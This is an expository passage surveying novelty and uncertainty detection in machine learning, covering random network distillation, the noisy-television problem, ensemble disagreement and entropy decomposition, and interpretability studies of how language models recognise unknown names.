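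They strengthen the effect by moving *z*, the flow's list of numbers for an image, towards its typical distance from the centre of the bell curve before reversing the flow. The move is larger when the original distance is less typical, so images with an unusual *z* come back more distorted. The average AUROC with ImageNet as the familiar data was above 0.95.

### Predicting the next observation

A system that acts over time can compare its predictions with what happens next. Most work on this form of prediction error comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns which actions bring reward. When rewards are rare, an agent that acts at random may never find one, so designers add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One such bonus is the forward-prediction error:

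bonus = ‖*o*ₜ₊₁ − *f*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ)‖²

Here *f* is a model that predicts the next observation, *o*ₜ₊₁, from the current observation *o*ₜ and the agent's action *a*ₜ. As the model learns about a place, its prediction error there shrinks, so the agent can get more reward by going elsewhere.

The bonus never disappears if the outcome is random. Suppose an action flips a coin, and the next observation is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 however many flips the model has learned from. In the standard thought experiment, an agent rewarded for prediction errors can collect the bonus forever by watching a "noisy television" that shows random static.

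Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, name four sources of prediction error:

1. **Scarce data.** The model has learned from few similar examples, as with a room the agent has entered only once.
2. **Randomness.** The correct answer varies even when the model's input is the same, as with the coin.
3. **A model that can't express the target.** The model lacks necessary information or is too simple, as when a model that can only draw straight lines predicts the path of a thrown ball.
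4. **Failed optimization.** The model could make good predictions with the right weights, but training doesn't find them.

A prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from scarce data. The size of the error doesn't identify its source, since an error of 0.25 could come from a room the agent has barely seen or from something other than scarce data.

### Predicting the output of a random network

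Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation (RND) to remove randomness and inadequate models as sources of error. Its prediction task has nothing to do with the world:

1. Create a target network *f* with random weights and never change them. It turns any input into a list of numbers.
2. Create a second network, the predictor *f̂*.
3. Train the predictor to match the target's output on every input the system encounters.
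4. Score a new input by how far apart the two outputs are.

score(*x*) = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

The target network is deterministic, and a predictor with the same architecture can represent it exactly. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes the predictor as a corrector that learns to cancel a random function. It cancels the function where there are data, and the remainder elsewhere is the novelty signal.

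To test the idea, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on sets of handwritten digits that mixed images of 0 with images of one other digit. They varied the other digit's share while keeping the total number of images fixed. Predictors trained on more images of that digit had lower error on new images of it. This supports the link between error and scarce data, but average errors don't show how well a threshold would separate individual novel images from familiar ones.

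The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Earlier methods without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level. Agents that received the RND bonus but no reward from the game consistently found more than half, and one run found 21. With the game's reward added, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally completed the level.

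The table gives average final scores on six games that are hard to explore.

| Game | No bonus | Forward prediction | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

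RND helped greatly on three games and made little difference on the others. These scores are indirect evidence about novelty detection, because they also depend on how well the agent learns to act. Rare situations are also not always useful. Once the agent had collected every reward it could reliably obtain, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations stayed rare in its experience because they are hard to reach.

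RND's score has no natural unit, so a designer must choose a threshold from the scores of earlier inputs. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns a robot-control policy, flags a state when its score is more than 1.28 standard deviations above the running average. If the scores follow a bell curve, this flags about a tenth of all states even when nothing has changed. The method limits extreme scores before adding them to the running average, so that a burst of novel states doesn't raise the threshold used to detect them.

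RND can also take features as inputs. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies it to the hidden states of a language model during training on mathematics problems, with one predictor and one random target per layer. Several middle layers gave a cleaner signal than the last layer alone.

### Static as an endless supply of new inputs

RND avoids one version of the noisy-television problem. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent with a forward-prediction bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because it could not predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. RND does not predict the next step, so its bonus is small in either room once its predictor has learned both.

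RND has more trouble with a television that shows fresh static. The target network's output for each image is fixed, but the images are random and practically never repeat, so the predictor always receives images it hasn't trained on. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a three-dimensional maze where one action displayed a new image of random noise, and RND still gave the television its highest bonuses.

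So RND removes randomness from the answers but not from the inputs. Each image of static is new in that it matches no earlier image, and its error comes from scarce data. But an agent that has seen thousands of such images has already encountered their source, so a high score is a false alarm under the definition that compares distributions. The predictor can eventually learn to match the target on static in general, but Hou, An and Du (2025) say in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that filtering out noise this way takes massive amounts of data, and that noise dominates exploration in the meantime.

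### Rewarding progress instead of error

An older way to handle the noisy television problem is to measure how much a model's predictions improve. A model makes no lasting progress at predicting coin flips, so they stop producing a bonus. Burda and colleagues thought such methods required too much computation to use at scale.

Hou and colleagues propose a cheaper version called Learning Progress Monitoring. It uses the forward-prediction error on a logarithmic scale and rewards the agent for the drop since the previous update of the model:

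bonus = expected log error before the update − log error after the update

If an update reduces the error in a new corridor from 0.4 to 0.1, the bonus is log 4, or about 1.39. For the coin, the error is 0.25 before and after, so the bonus is zero. The bonus is also zero for a corridor that the model has already learned to predict, because updates no longer reduce the error.

Hou and colleagues estimate the first term by training a second network to predict the old model's error from the current observation and action. The network's prediction is an average for similar situations. The more obvious method, keeping the old model and running it again, gives a single error, which can be unusually low by chance and make the bonus negative even when the model has learned something.

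They prove that, if observation noise is bell-shaped, the bonus is at least proportional to the information gained about the model's weights, and that the two reach zero together. They call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain, but this lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger bonus means a larger gain. In their experiments, agents with this bonus explored more of a maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents with competing bonuses when noise was present.

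Another approach subtracts the noise from the prediction error. Hou and colleagues list a 2022 method by Mavor-Parker and colleagues in which the model predicts both the next observation and its variance. For the coin, subtracting a correctly predicted variance of 0.25 from the error leaves zero.

Learning progress is much more useful for an agent that keeps training than for a deployed classifier with fixed weights, which makes no progress on any input. Progress can also be zero for an input that is both novel and hard to learn, so low progress doesn't show that the input is familiar.

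### When the predictor generalizes too well

RND can also give novel inputs low scores. The predictor can express the target exactly, so training could in principle find weights that match the target everywhere, and even novel inputs would then have small errors. Burda and colleagues considered this objection but reported that ordinary training didn't generalize that far in their digit experiment.

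Later work found partial versions of the problem. In *Self-supervised network distillation*, Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023) report that RND's signal fades as the predictor adapts. They also report that RND detects only large changes, because a random target gives similar outputs for similar situations. They therefore train the target as well, so that its outputs for similar situations differ more. Their agents completed the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Pecháč and colleagues believed no method based on internal motivation had done so before, although Burda and colleagues had reported a run that passed the level once.

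Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, show the failure in two dimensions. They trained RND on points arranged in a ring. The middle of the ring contained no training data, but its scores were low and overlapped with those of the ring.

Their explanation involves both networks. The target's output can be divided into patterns, some of which the predictor learns easily and some of which it barely learns. For a pattern *i*, the error left on the training data is proportional to

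(λ / (λᵢ + λ))² × *q*ᵢ

Here λᵢ measures how easily the predictor learns the pattern, *q*ᵢ is how much the target varies in that pattern, and λ is a constant that keeps the fit from being perfect. Suppose λ is 1, and λᵢ is 99 for an easy pattern and 1 for a hard one. The first factor is then 0.0001 for the easy pattern and 0.25 for the hard one. If the target has 99 units of variation in the easy pattern and 1 in the hard one, the error is about 0.26. If it has 50 units in each, the error is about 12.5.

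Because a random target usually has the same architecture as the predictor, much of its variation is likely to be in patterns that the predictor learns easily. The formula covers only training inputs, where a larger error does not in itself help detect novelty. Jeong and colleagues argue that the same structure determines the error on other inputs, because a target that changes quickly is hard to extrapolate beyond the data.

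They therefore replace the target network with a set of random waves. Each output is √2 cos(ω·*x* + *b*), with ω and *b* chosen at random. Lowering a setting α makes the waves rise and fall faster, and the predictor can't match these faster waves far from its training data.

Jeong and colleagues tested the change on agents that learn from recorded data and use the RND score to penalize actions unlike the recorded ones. Over 18 datasets of simulated walking and running, the agents averaged 82.5 with ordinary RND and 87.8 with random waves. Distributional RND (DRND), an earlier variant with several random targets, averaged 85.9. On six maze tasks, the averages were 61.0 with ordinary RND, 76.6 with random waves and 76.0 with DRND, so the gain over DRND was small. They also tuned α separately for each dataset.

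A small α makes the noisy television problem worse. Suppose two observations of the same situation differ only by random noise with standard deviation σ in *q* coordinates. The expected correlation between the target's outputs for them is (1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−*q*/2). With 10 noisy coordinates, the correlation is 0.004 when α equals σ and 0.91 when α is ten times σ. At the smaller α, the two outputs are almost unrelated, so the noise can look like novelty. The larger α may also make the outputs similar for observations that differ in ways that matter. Jeong and colleagues accept that their method doesn't eliminate the problem, and suggest using a separate α for noisy coordinates if a designer can identify them.

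### What the random-network error measures

RND was in use for years before anyone established what its error measures. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for infinitely wide networks by comparing RND with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. If RND's networks have *K* outputs, half their average squared error has exactly the same distribution as the variance among *K* + 1 ensemble members of the same architecture.

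The result explains why errors on a meaningless task can be informative about real tasks. The random target replaces a second randomly initialized network, and the error depends on where the training data are, not on the labels. The result also means that in this limit RND can be no better than an ensemble of the same kind. The low scores inside the ring are consistent with this, since separately trained networks can agree in a region where none of them has data.

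Zanger and colleagues also construct a different target whose errors follow the exact Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network, apart from its mean. The posterior describes which predictions remain plausible after taking the data into account, given assumptions made beforehand. In experiments with ten training points, the differences between RND and ensembles shrank as the networks became wider. Unlike ordinary networks, infinitely wide ones don't learn new features during training, and Zanger and colleagues leave open the question of the relationship at ordinary widths.

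RND also has no fixed rate at which its score should fall as similar inputs accumulate. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by deliberately adding noise to the target. Each time the agent visits a situation, the target outputs a fresh sample from a bell curve with fixed mean μ and variance σ². After *n* visits, the best prediction is the average of the *n* samples, and its expected squared distance from μ is σ²/*n*. If σ² is 1, this is 1 after one visit and 0.01 after 100.

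The bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and the mean μ. Because it uses the mean instead of a fresh sample, the added noise doesn't keep the bonus high. Up to a constant factor, the bonus is at most the sum of σ²/*n* and a term for how far the predictor is from the best one. Setting σ to zero gives ordinary RND. Fang and colleagues show that as DRND uses more targets, it approaches their method.

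The σ²/*n* term gives the score a clear meaning when situations repeat exactly, as they can in a simple game. Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so the count *n* would be zero for nearly every new image, even one that resembles earlier images. For such inputs, the score depends on how the predictor generalizes from other images, which *n* doesn't determine.

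## Disagreement between models

A detector can give the same input to several models trained separately on the same task and flag the input if their answers differ. This measures disagreement more directly than random network distillation, whose error measures the same thing for infinitely wide networks.

### Why models that fit the same data can differ

Suppose the training data consist of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line *y* = *x* and the curve *y* = *x*² both pass through these points. The two models predict 0.5 and 0.25 at *x* = 0.5, but 10 and 100 at *x* = 10.

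In a neural network, the random starting weights help determine which of the possible fits training finds. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, works this out exactly for linear models with more weights than training examples. Suppose each input has two features, and the second is zero in every training example. The second weight then has no effect on the training error, so it keeps its starting value. If starting values have a standard deviation of α, the models' predictions have a variance of 4α² for an input whose second feature is 2, and agree completely for one whose second feature is 0.

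Young objects that the size of this disagreement depends on α, a training setting, and not on what anyone knows about the second weight. This matters less for detecting novelty than for estimating how large an error to expect, because in this linear case a larger α increases every input's disagreement by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

### Ways to obtain several models

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the models in an ensemble as having the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The ensemble averages the models' predictions.

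Networks from cross-validation each train on a different part of the data, so they don't form a deep ensemble, and their disagreement also reflects differences in the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) finds that several studies of medical images have nonetheless treated this disagreement as if it came from a deep ensemble.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and this method leaves it on afterward. Each time an input passes through the network, it uses different units and gives a slightly different answer. According to *Lost in the Folds*, deep ensembles have often done better than dropout on novel inputs.

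A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a distribution describing which weights are plausible before training. Training turns the prior into a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. A detector draws several sets of weights from the posterior and compares their predictions. Designers have to approximate the posterior, for example by giving each weight its own bell curve. The Laplace approximation instead fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network.

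In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) regards deep ensembles as another rough approximation to the posterior. Randomness in the starting weights and in training produces varied solutions, and the usual penalty on large weights acts as a prior.

### Dividing the entropy

If *M* models give an input the class probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*_M, with average *p̄*, the entropy of the average has two parts:

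*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *H*(*p*ₘ) + *I*

The first part is the average entropy of the individual models. The second, *I*, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which measures how much the models disagree. Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

The table applies the formula to two models that distinguish cats from dogs, with entropy in bits.

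| Probabilities of "cat" | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in both of the first two rows, so only the individual predictions show whether the models disagree or are both unsure. If the image in the third row shows an airplane, both models make the same confident error, and neither the total nor the disagreement shows the error.

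Some researchers divide the variance of the prediction instead. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers this because mutual information lacks several properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. In the first row, disagreement accounts for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25.

### The case for disagreement as a novelty score

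*probly* (2026) gives the usual argument that epistemic uncertainty should reflect gaps in a model's knowledge, and that an input from a distribution absent from its training data is the clearest case of such a gap. An ensemble can detect these inputs only if its members' predictions agree near the training data and diverge away from it.

Several tests support the argument. *probly* found that a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet detected both near and far novelty clearly better than a single network did. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and found mutual information the most reliable, although its advantage can depend on the kind of shift. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) treated records of adults in intensive care as familiar and records of newborns as novel. With five networks, the AUROC was 0.752 for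 mutual information, 0.750 for variance and 0.701 for low confidence.

But the method doesn't guarantee that models will disagree about novel inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that neither dropout nor an ensemble compares an input with the training data. A designer therefore has to test whether the models disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

It is also unclear whether ensembles are better detectors because their members disagree. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, left three classes out of training and used them as novel data. The average entropy, supposedly the aleatoric part, often detected these classes better than the disagreement did. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) discusses similar results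 where the two kinds of estimate detected novel inputs about equally well. The epistemic estimates were also as good as the aleatoric ones at predicting where human labellers disagreed. Some of an ensemble's advantage may therefore come from better probabilities.

### What more familiar data does to the uncertainty

Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty depends on how much familiar data a model has, while an input's novelty does not. As familiar data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on one set of weights and the uncertainty disappears. A classifier trained on cats and dogs would then have no epistemic uncertainty about an airplane, even though an airplane is neither.

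One experiment took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a final layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, using the Laplace approximation to the posterior over the layer's weights. As the training data grew, the posterior contracted and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching the performance of a model with a single fixed set of weights.

A linear model shows why this can happen. Suppose a model predicts *y* = *wx*, where *w* has a prior variance of 1 and the observations have noise of variance 1. If *n* familiar inputs have an average square of 0.01, the posterior variance of *w* is 1/(1 + 0.01*n*). For an input at *x* = 5, about 50 times as large as a typical familiar one, the epistemic variance of the prediction is 12.5 after 100 examples and about 0.25 after 10,000, even though the input is equally far from the familiar ones in both cases. The extra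 examples reduce uncertainty about the slope, but the variance doesn't include any uncertainty about whether the relationship is a straight line.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats that question as a separate kind of uncertainty, ontological uncertainty, which is about whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate. An example would be a cat-dog classifier that has no category for airplanes.

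However, more data reduce epistemic uncertainty only if they contain information about what is unknown. If every familiar input in the linear example had been zero, the variance at *x* = 5 would have stayed at 25. So Li and colleagues' limiting argument applies when familiar data eventually determine all of a model's weights, which does not happen for every model.

### Whether the uncertainty has only two kinds

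Young uses a similar case to question the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In a version with two rooms, every label in room A is a fresh coin toss. In room B, a single hidden coin toss made in advance set every label to heads or every label to tails. All the training data come from room A, and the task is to predict a label in room B.

The uncertainty is 1 bit. By the standard measure, all of it is epistemic, because anyone who knew the result of the hidden toss would have none. This contradicts a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. A million more tosses from room A would reveal nothing about room B, though a single label from room B would settle the question.

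Young resolves this by dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source can remove and a part that only data from a different source can remove. In practice, the boundary is gradual. If one training example in 1,000 came from room B, the expected uncertainty would still be about 0.9 bits after 100 examples but less than 0.01 bits after 5,000.

Young argues that working systems rely on the literal definition, even if researchers may mean only that some data, from somewhere, would reduce the uncertainty. For example, some systems choose inputs with high epistemic uncertainty and respond by collecting more data from the usual source, which could never settle the question about room B.

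Sale and colleagues, cited in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), consider the basic distinction sound and blame the problems on current mathematical frameworks. Young's argument is compatible with that view because it keeps aleatoric uncertainty as a separate kind. Young's practical point is that a designer can't determine from one epistemic score whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

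### Why disagreement shrinks in large models

Disagreement can also shrink without any new data. Kirsch shows this by grouping networks into several ensembles and measuring the disagreement between the ensembles' averages. Suppose four networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, a disagreement of 0.53 bits. If each group contains one 0.9 network and one 0.1 network, both groups average 0.5 and the disagreement between them is zero, although the networks within each group still disagree by 0.53 bits. As groups of independently trained networks grow, their averages approach the same value and the disagreement between groups goes to zero.

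Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, in groups of one to 12, using house numbers as novel images. As the groups grew, disagreement about the house numbers shrank and the AUROC slowly fell. Kirsch describes the fall as modest but large enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines such as low confidence.

The number of groups also fell in this test, from 24 to two. Christensen and colleagues show that the usual estimate of disagreement is too low on average when there are few models, so this drop alone could have lowered the measured disagreement. But Kirsch found the same collapse in a one-dimensional curve-fitting problem where the number of groups stayed at ten while their size rose from 1 to 64.

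Kirsch hypothesizes that a large network acts like an ensemble because its wide layers average the outputs of many units. To look for hidden ensembles, Kirsch selected ten different subsets of the weights in one wide network trained on handwritten digits. The subsets disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. This fits the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove that averaging causes the collapse.

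Kirsch also suggests a link to a theory in which infinitely wide networks all learn the same function. The theory can't hold for every such network, because members of the infinitely wide ensembles that Zanger and colleagues compared with random network distillation still disagree.

Smaller disagreement doesn't always make detection worse. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten digit classifiers and used images of clothing as novel data. When the networks became 128 times wider, the average difference in mutual information, which measures disagreement, between novel and familiar images fell from 0.188 to 0.100. The AUROC could still rise, from 0.824 to 0.848, because it depends only on how the images are ranked. A designer would need a new threshold for the wider networks. The result may not hold for harder data. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found significantly worse detection when they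 widened similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Christensen and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks with 4 million to 41 million weights. Disagreement fell to about 20% of the total entropy in the largest networks, while detection improved. They attribute part of this drop to the small number of models.

Suppose four of five models are certain that an image shows a cat, and the fifth gives "cat" a probability of 99%. The average prediction is 99.8%, with an entropy of 0.021 bits, and disagreement accounts for only 22% of that entropy. This is the largest share possible for five models and two classes at that entropy. With 500 models, one could be certain of "dog" and the rest certain of "cat". The average prediction would again be 99.8%, but all of the entropy would come from disagreement. The share of disagreement is therefore low for confident average predictions partly because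 ensembles are small.

### Why models trained alike make the same errors

Members of a deep ensemble share the same training examples, architecture and loss, and differ only in their random seeds, so they tend to rely on the same features. If one member mistakes an airplane's wings for a cat's ears, the others may well do the same. Repeated answers from one language model are even less independent, since they all come from the same weights.

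*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained graph neural networks, which process data as points joined by links, learned very similar functions. These networks smooth information across neighbouring points, which limits how much they can differ. They kept agreeing under covariate shift, even as their errors grew. In those tests, an ensemble improved a standard measure of prediction quality by less than 3%.

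More thorough training can remove disagreement between models even when epistemic uncertainty remains. Young considers predictors that learn from many versions of a problem, each with its own hidden coin toss. In a noisy version of the two-room problem, labels in room B match the hidden toss 90% of the time. A model given the toss would assign heads a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, while the best prediction without it is 0.5. The true epistemic uncertainty is therefore 0.53 bits, as in the first row of the table. But every well-trained network learns to predict 0.5, so the networks agree. In Young's experiment, disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end.

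Here the total entropy is still 1 bit, so a detector that used it would flag the input. The standard decomposition would attribute the uncertainty to randomness in the data.

### Small datasets, priors and diversity

The strongest evidence for Bayesian methods comes from small datasets, where many different models fit the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared ordinary networks with Bayesian ones, drawing 500 sets of weights from each posterior. The table gives the average AUROC over four novel datasets.

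| Familiar data | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian, total entropy | Bayesian, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 digits | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 digits | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.687 |

Part of the advantage with 500 digits probably comes from better classification, since the Bayesian network was 92.6% accurate and the ordinary one 84.2%. Better classification explains less of the advantage with 5,000 digits, where the accuracies were 97.9% and 97.0%.

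Mutual information also became a better detector as the digit dataset grew, whereas Li and colleagues found that adding familiar data made detection worse. Both can happen because more data can reduce disagreement about familiar inputs, which helps detection, and about novel inputs, which hurts it. Raina and Schmah tested only up to 5,000 images, so their results don't show whether the improvement continues with larger datasets.

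On CIFAR-10, mutual information did much worse than an ordinary network's entropy. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior. For digits they used a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve for each weight, which allows more varied solutions. For CIFAR-10 they used a single bell curve per weight, based on a network pretrained on ImageNet. This is plausible because a prior that keeps weights close to one pretrained network limits how much the models can disagree. But the architecture, images and pretraining changed along with the prior, so the comparison doesn't isolate the prior's effect.

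Designers can also make an ensemble more diverse. Christensen and colleagues found that adding members improved detection, whether they used disagreement or average entropy as the score. But adding members of the same kind can't correct an error they all share, and starting the networks further apart can create disagreement unrelated to missing knowledge. Young points to work by Osband and colleagues (2018), which shows that if designers draw the starting weights from the prior and keep training anchored to them, the members become samples from the posterior. Their disagreement then reflects the prior and the data, so it is only as informative about novel inputs as the prior is.

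## How language models register what they do not know

A cat-and-dog classifier has a short list of classes, so a designer can tell which inputs fall outside it. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from much of the web, and nobody has a full list of what that text contains. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) note in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* that the boundary between familiar and novel inputs has become blurry for such models.

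An input can be new to a language model in several ways. Its subject or wording may be unlike the training text. It may be ordinary text about a person or fact the model never learned about, or it may set a task the model can't do. It may also look familiar while the network processes it in an unusual way.

### Unfamiliar text

A language model is also a density model, because it assigns a probability to every text. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the log-probability of a text *s* with *N* tokens is the sum

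log *P*(*s*) = Σᵢ log *P*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

A detector can flag texts when this number is low, but long texts always have low probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.2, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 10 million and a text of 20 tokens about 1 in 100 trillion. Designers therefore often divide the sum by *N*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, say this correction has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

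Dividing a text's log-probability by its length doesn't correct for rare wording. Suppose a bank's assistant receives two requests of equal length. One is about a lost card, written in old-fashioned English, and has a log-probability of −60. The other asks for a soup recipe in everyday words and has a log-probability of −30. A low-likelihood rule flags the lost-card request first, even though the soup request is the one unrelated to banking.

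A likelihood ratio can correct this, as it can for smooth images. The designer trains a copy of the model further on banking requests and subtracts the copy's log-probability from the original's. If the copy gives the lost-card request −45 and the soup request −35, the scores are −15 and 5, so the soup request now looks more novel. The old-fashioned wording lowers both models' probabilities, so its effect mostly cancels. However, this score measures distance from the bank's business, so a request can score high even if the original model was trained on similar text, which may include thousands of soup recipes.

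Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, group detectors for text by whether the designer has novel examples, labels for the familiar ones, or neither. Shaheen and Mendelson's detector needs neither, and it doesn't require further training of the language model. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes) as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. The detector works in four steps:

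1. Run a text through the model and convert each layer's activations into features.
2. Average the features over the tokens, discard those that are common in all text, and keep the ten strongest in each layer.
3. Using only in-scope texts, estimate how often feature *i* in one layer leads to feature *j* in the next, which gives a probability *p*(*j*|*i*).
4. Score a new text by its average −log *p*(*j*|*i*).

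The transitions contain information that single layers lack. A simpler version of the method checked whether a text's features had occurred together in texts that were in scope. Its average AUROC over 12 pairings was 0.845 with features from one layer and 0.916 with pairs of features from neighbouring layers.

The full detector was competitive with the likelihood ratio on three collections where the novel requests resembled the familiar ones. It did much worse with the smaller of two Gemma 2 models on CLINC150, which divides requests into 150 narrow kinds. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse for this collection, because many kinds of request activate the same ones. Image classifiers have a similar problem when a novel class shares its features with a known one.

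### Features that mark known and unknown names

A question about an unknown person can consist entirely of ordinary words, so its likelihood may reveal little. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features inside Gemma 2 that respond to whether the model can recall facts about a name. Their method had four steps:

1. Ask the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. Count a name as known if the model gets at least two facts right, and as unknown if it gets them all wrong.
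2. Record the activations at the last token of each name and convert them into features with a sparse autoencoder.
3. For each feature, subtract the share of known names that activate it from the share of unknown names that do.
4. Find each feature's smallest difference across the four types of name, and choose the feature for which this is largest.

The last step favours general features. A feature with differences of 0.9 for players, films and cities but 0.1 for songs ranks below one with 0.6 for all four types. Reversing the subtraction finds a feature for known names.

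The best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of the basketball player's name, and on the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often.

They then tested whether the features affect what the model does. They strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined to answer almost every time. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in larger models, and the added signal was about twice the size of the normal activations, so the experiment is better evidence that the feature can cause refusals than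 of how much it affects them in ordinary use.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features influenced which. They then suppressed or strengthened groups of features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

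In their account, the model declines by default because a group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user addresses it as an assistant. If the question contains a well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress the "can't answer" group and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" didn't activate the known-name features, so the model said it could find no record of him. When the researchers strengthened those features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

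### A familiar name and an unfamiliar fact

This mechanism can fail because it responds to the name in a question rather than the particular fact being asked about. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

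Several features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they reduced the activity of the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. So recognising a name can make an answer less reliable by removing the barrier to guessing.

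These experiments support the explanation but leave it incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that interesting effects required interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. Strengthening the features for unknown names also didn't make the model refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured the difference between familiarity and accuracy in four Polish language models. The test used 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names for each of four subjects (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). The score measured how concentrated a layer's activity was in a few neurons just before the model began to answer.

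This score separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every model and subject. It separated famous names from real but obscure ones about as well, so the result didn't depend on odd features of the invented names. The number of tokens in an athlete's name gave an AUROC of at most 0.68, so name length explains little of the separation.

Accuracy was much lower and depended heavily on the model's size. The table shows how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly, as judged by another language model. The lenient judge ignored harmless omissions and cut-off answers.

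| Model size (billions of weights) | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 | 19 | 33 |

Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict counts are somewhat too low because the judge didn't allow for the length limit on answers. But even under the lenient judge, the smallest model failed on 36 athletes whose names its activations marked as familiar.

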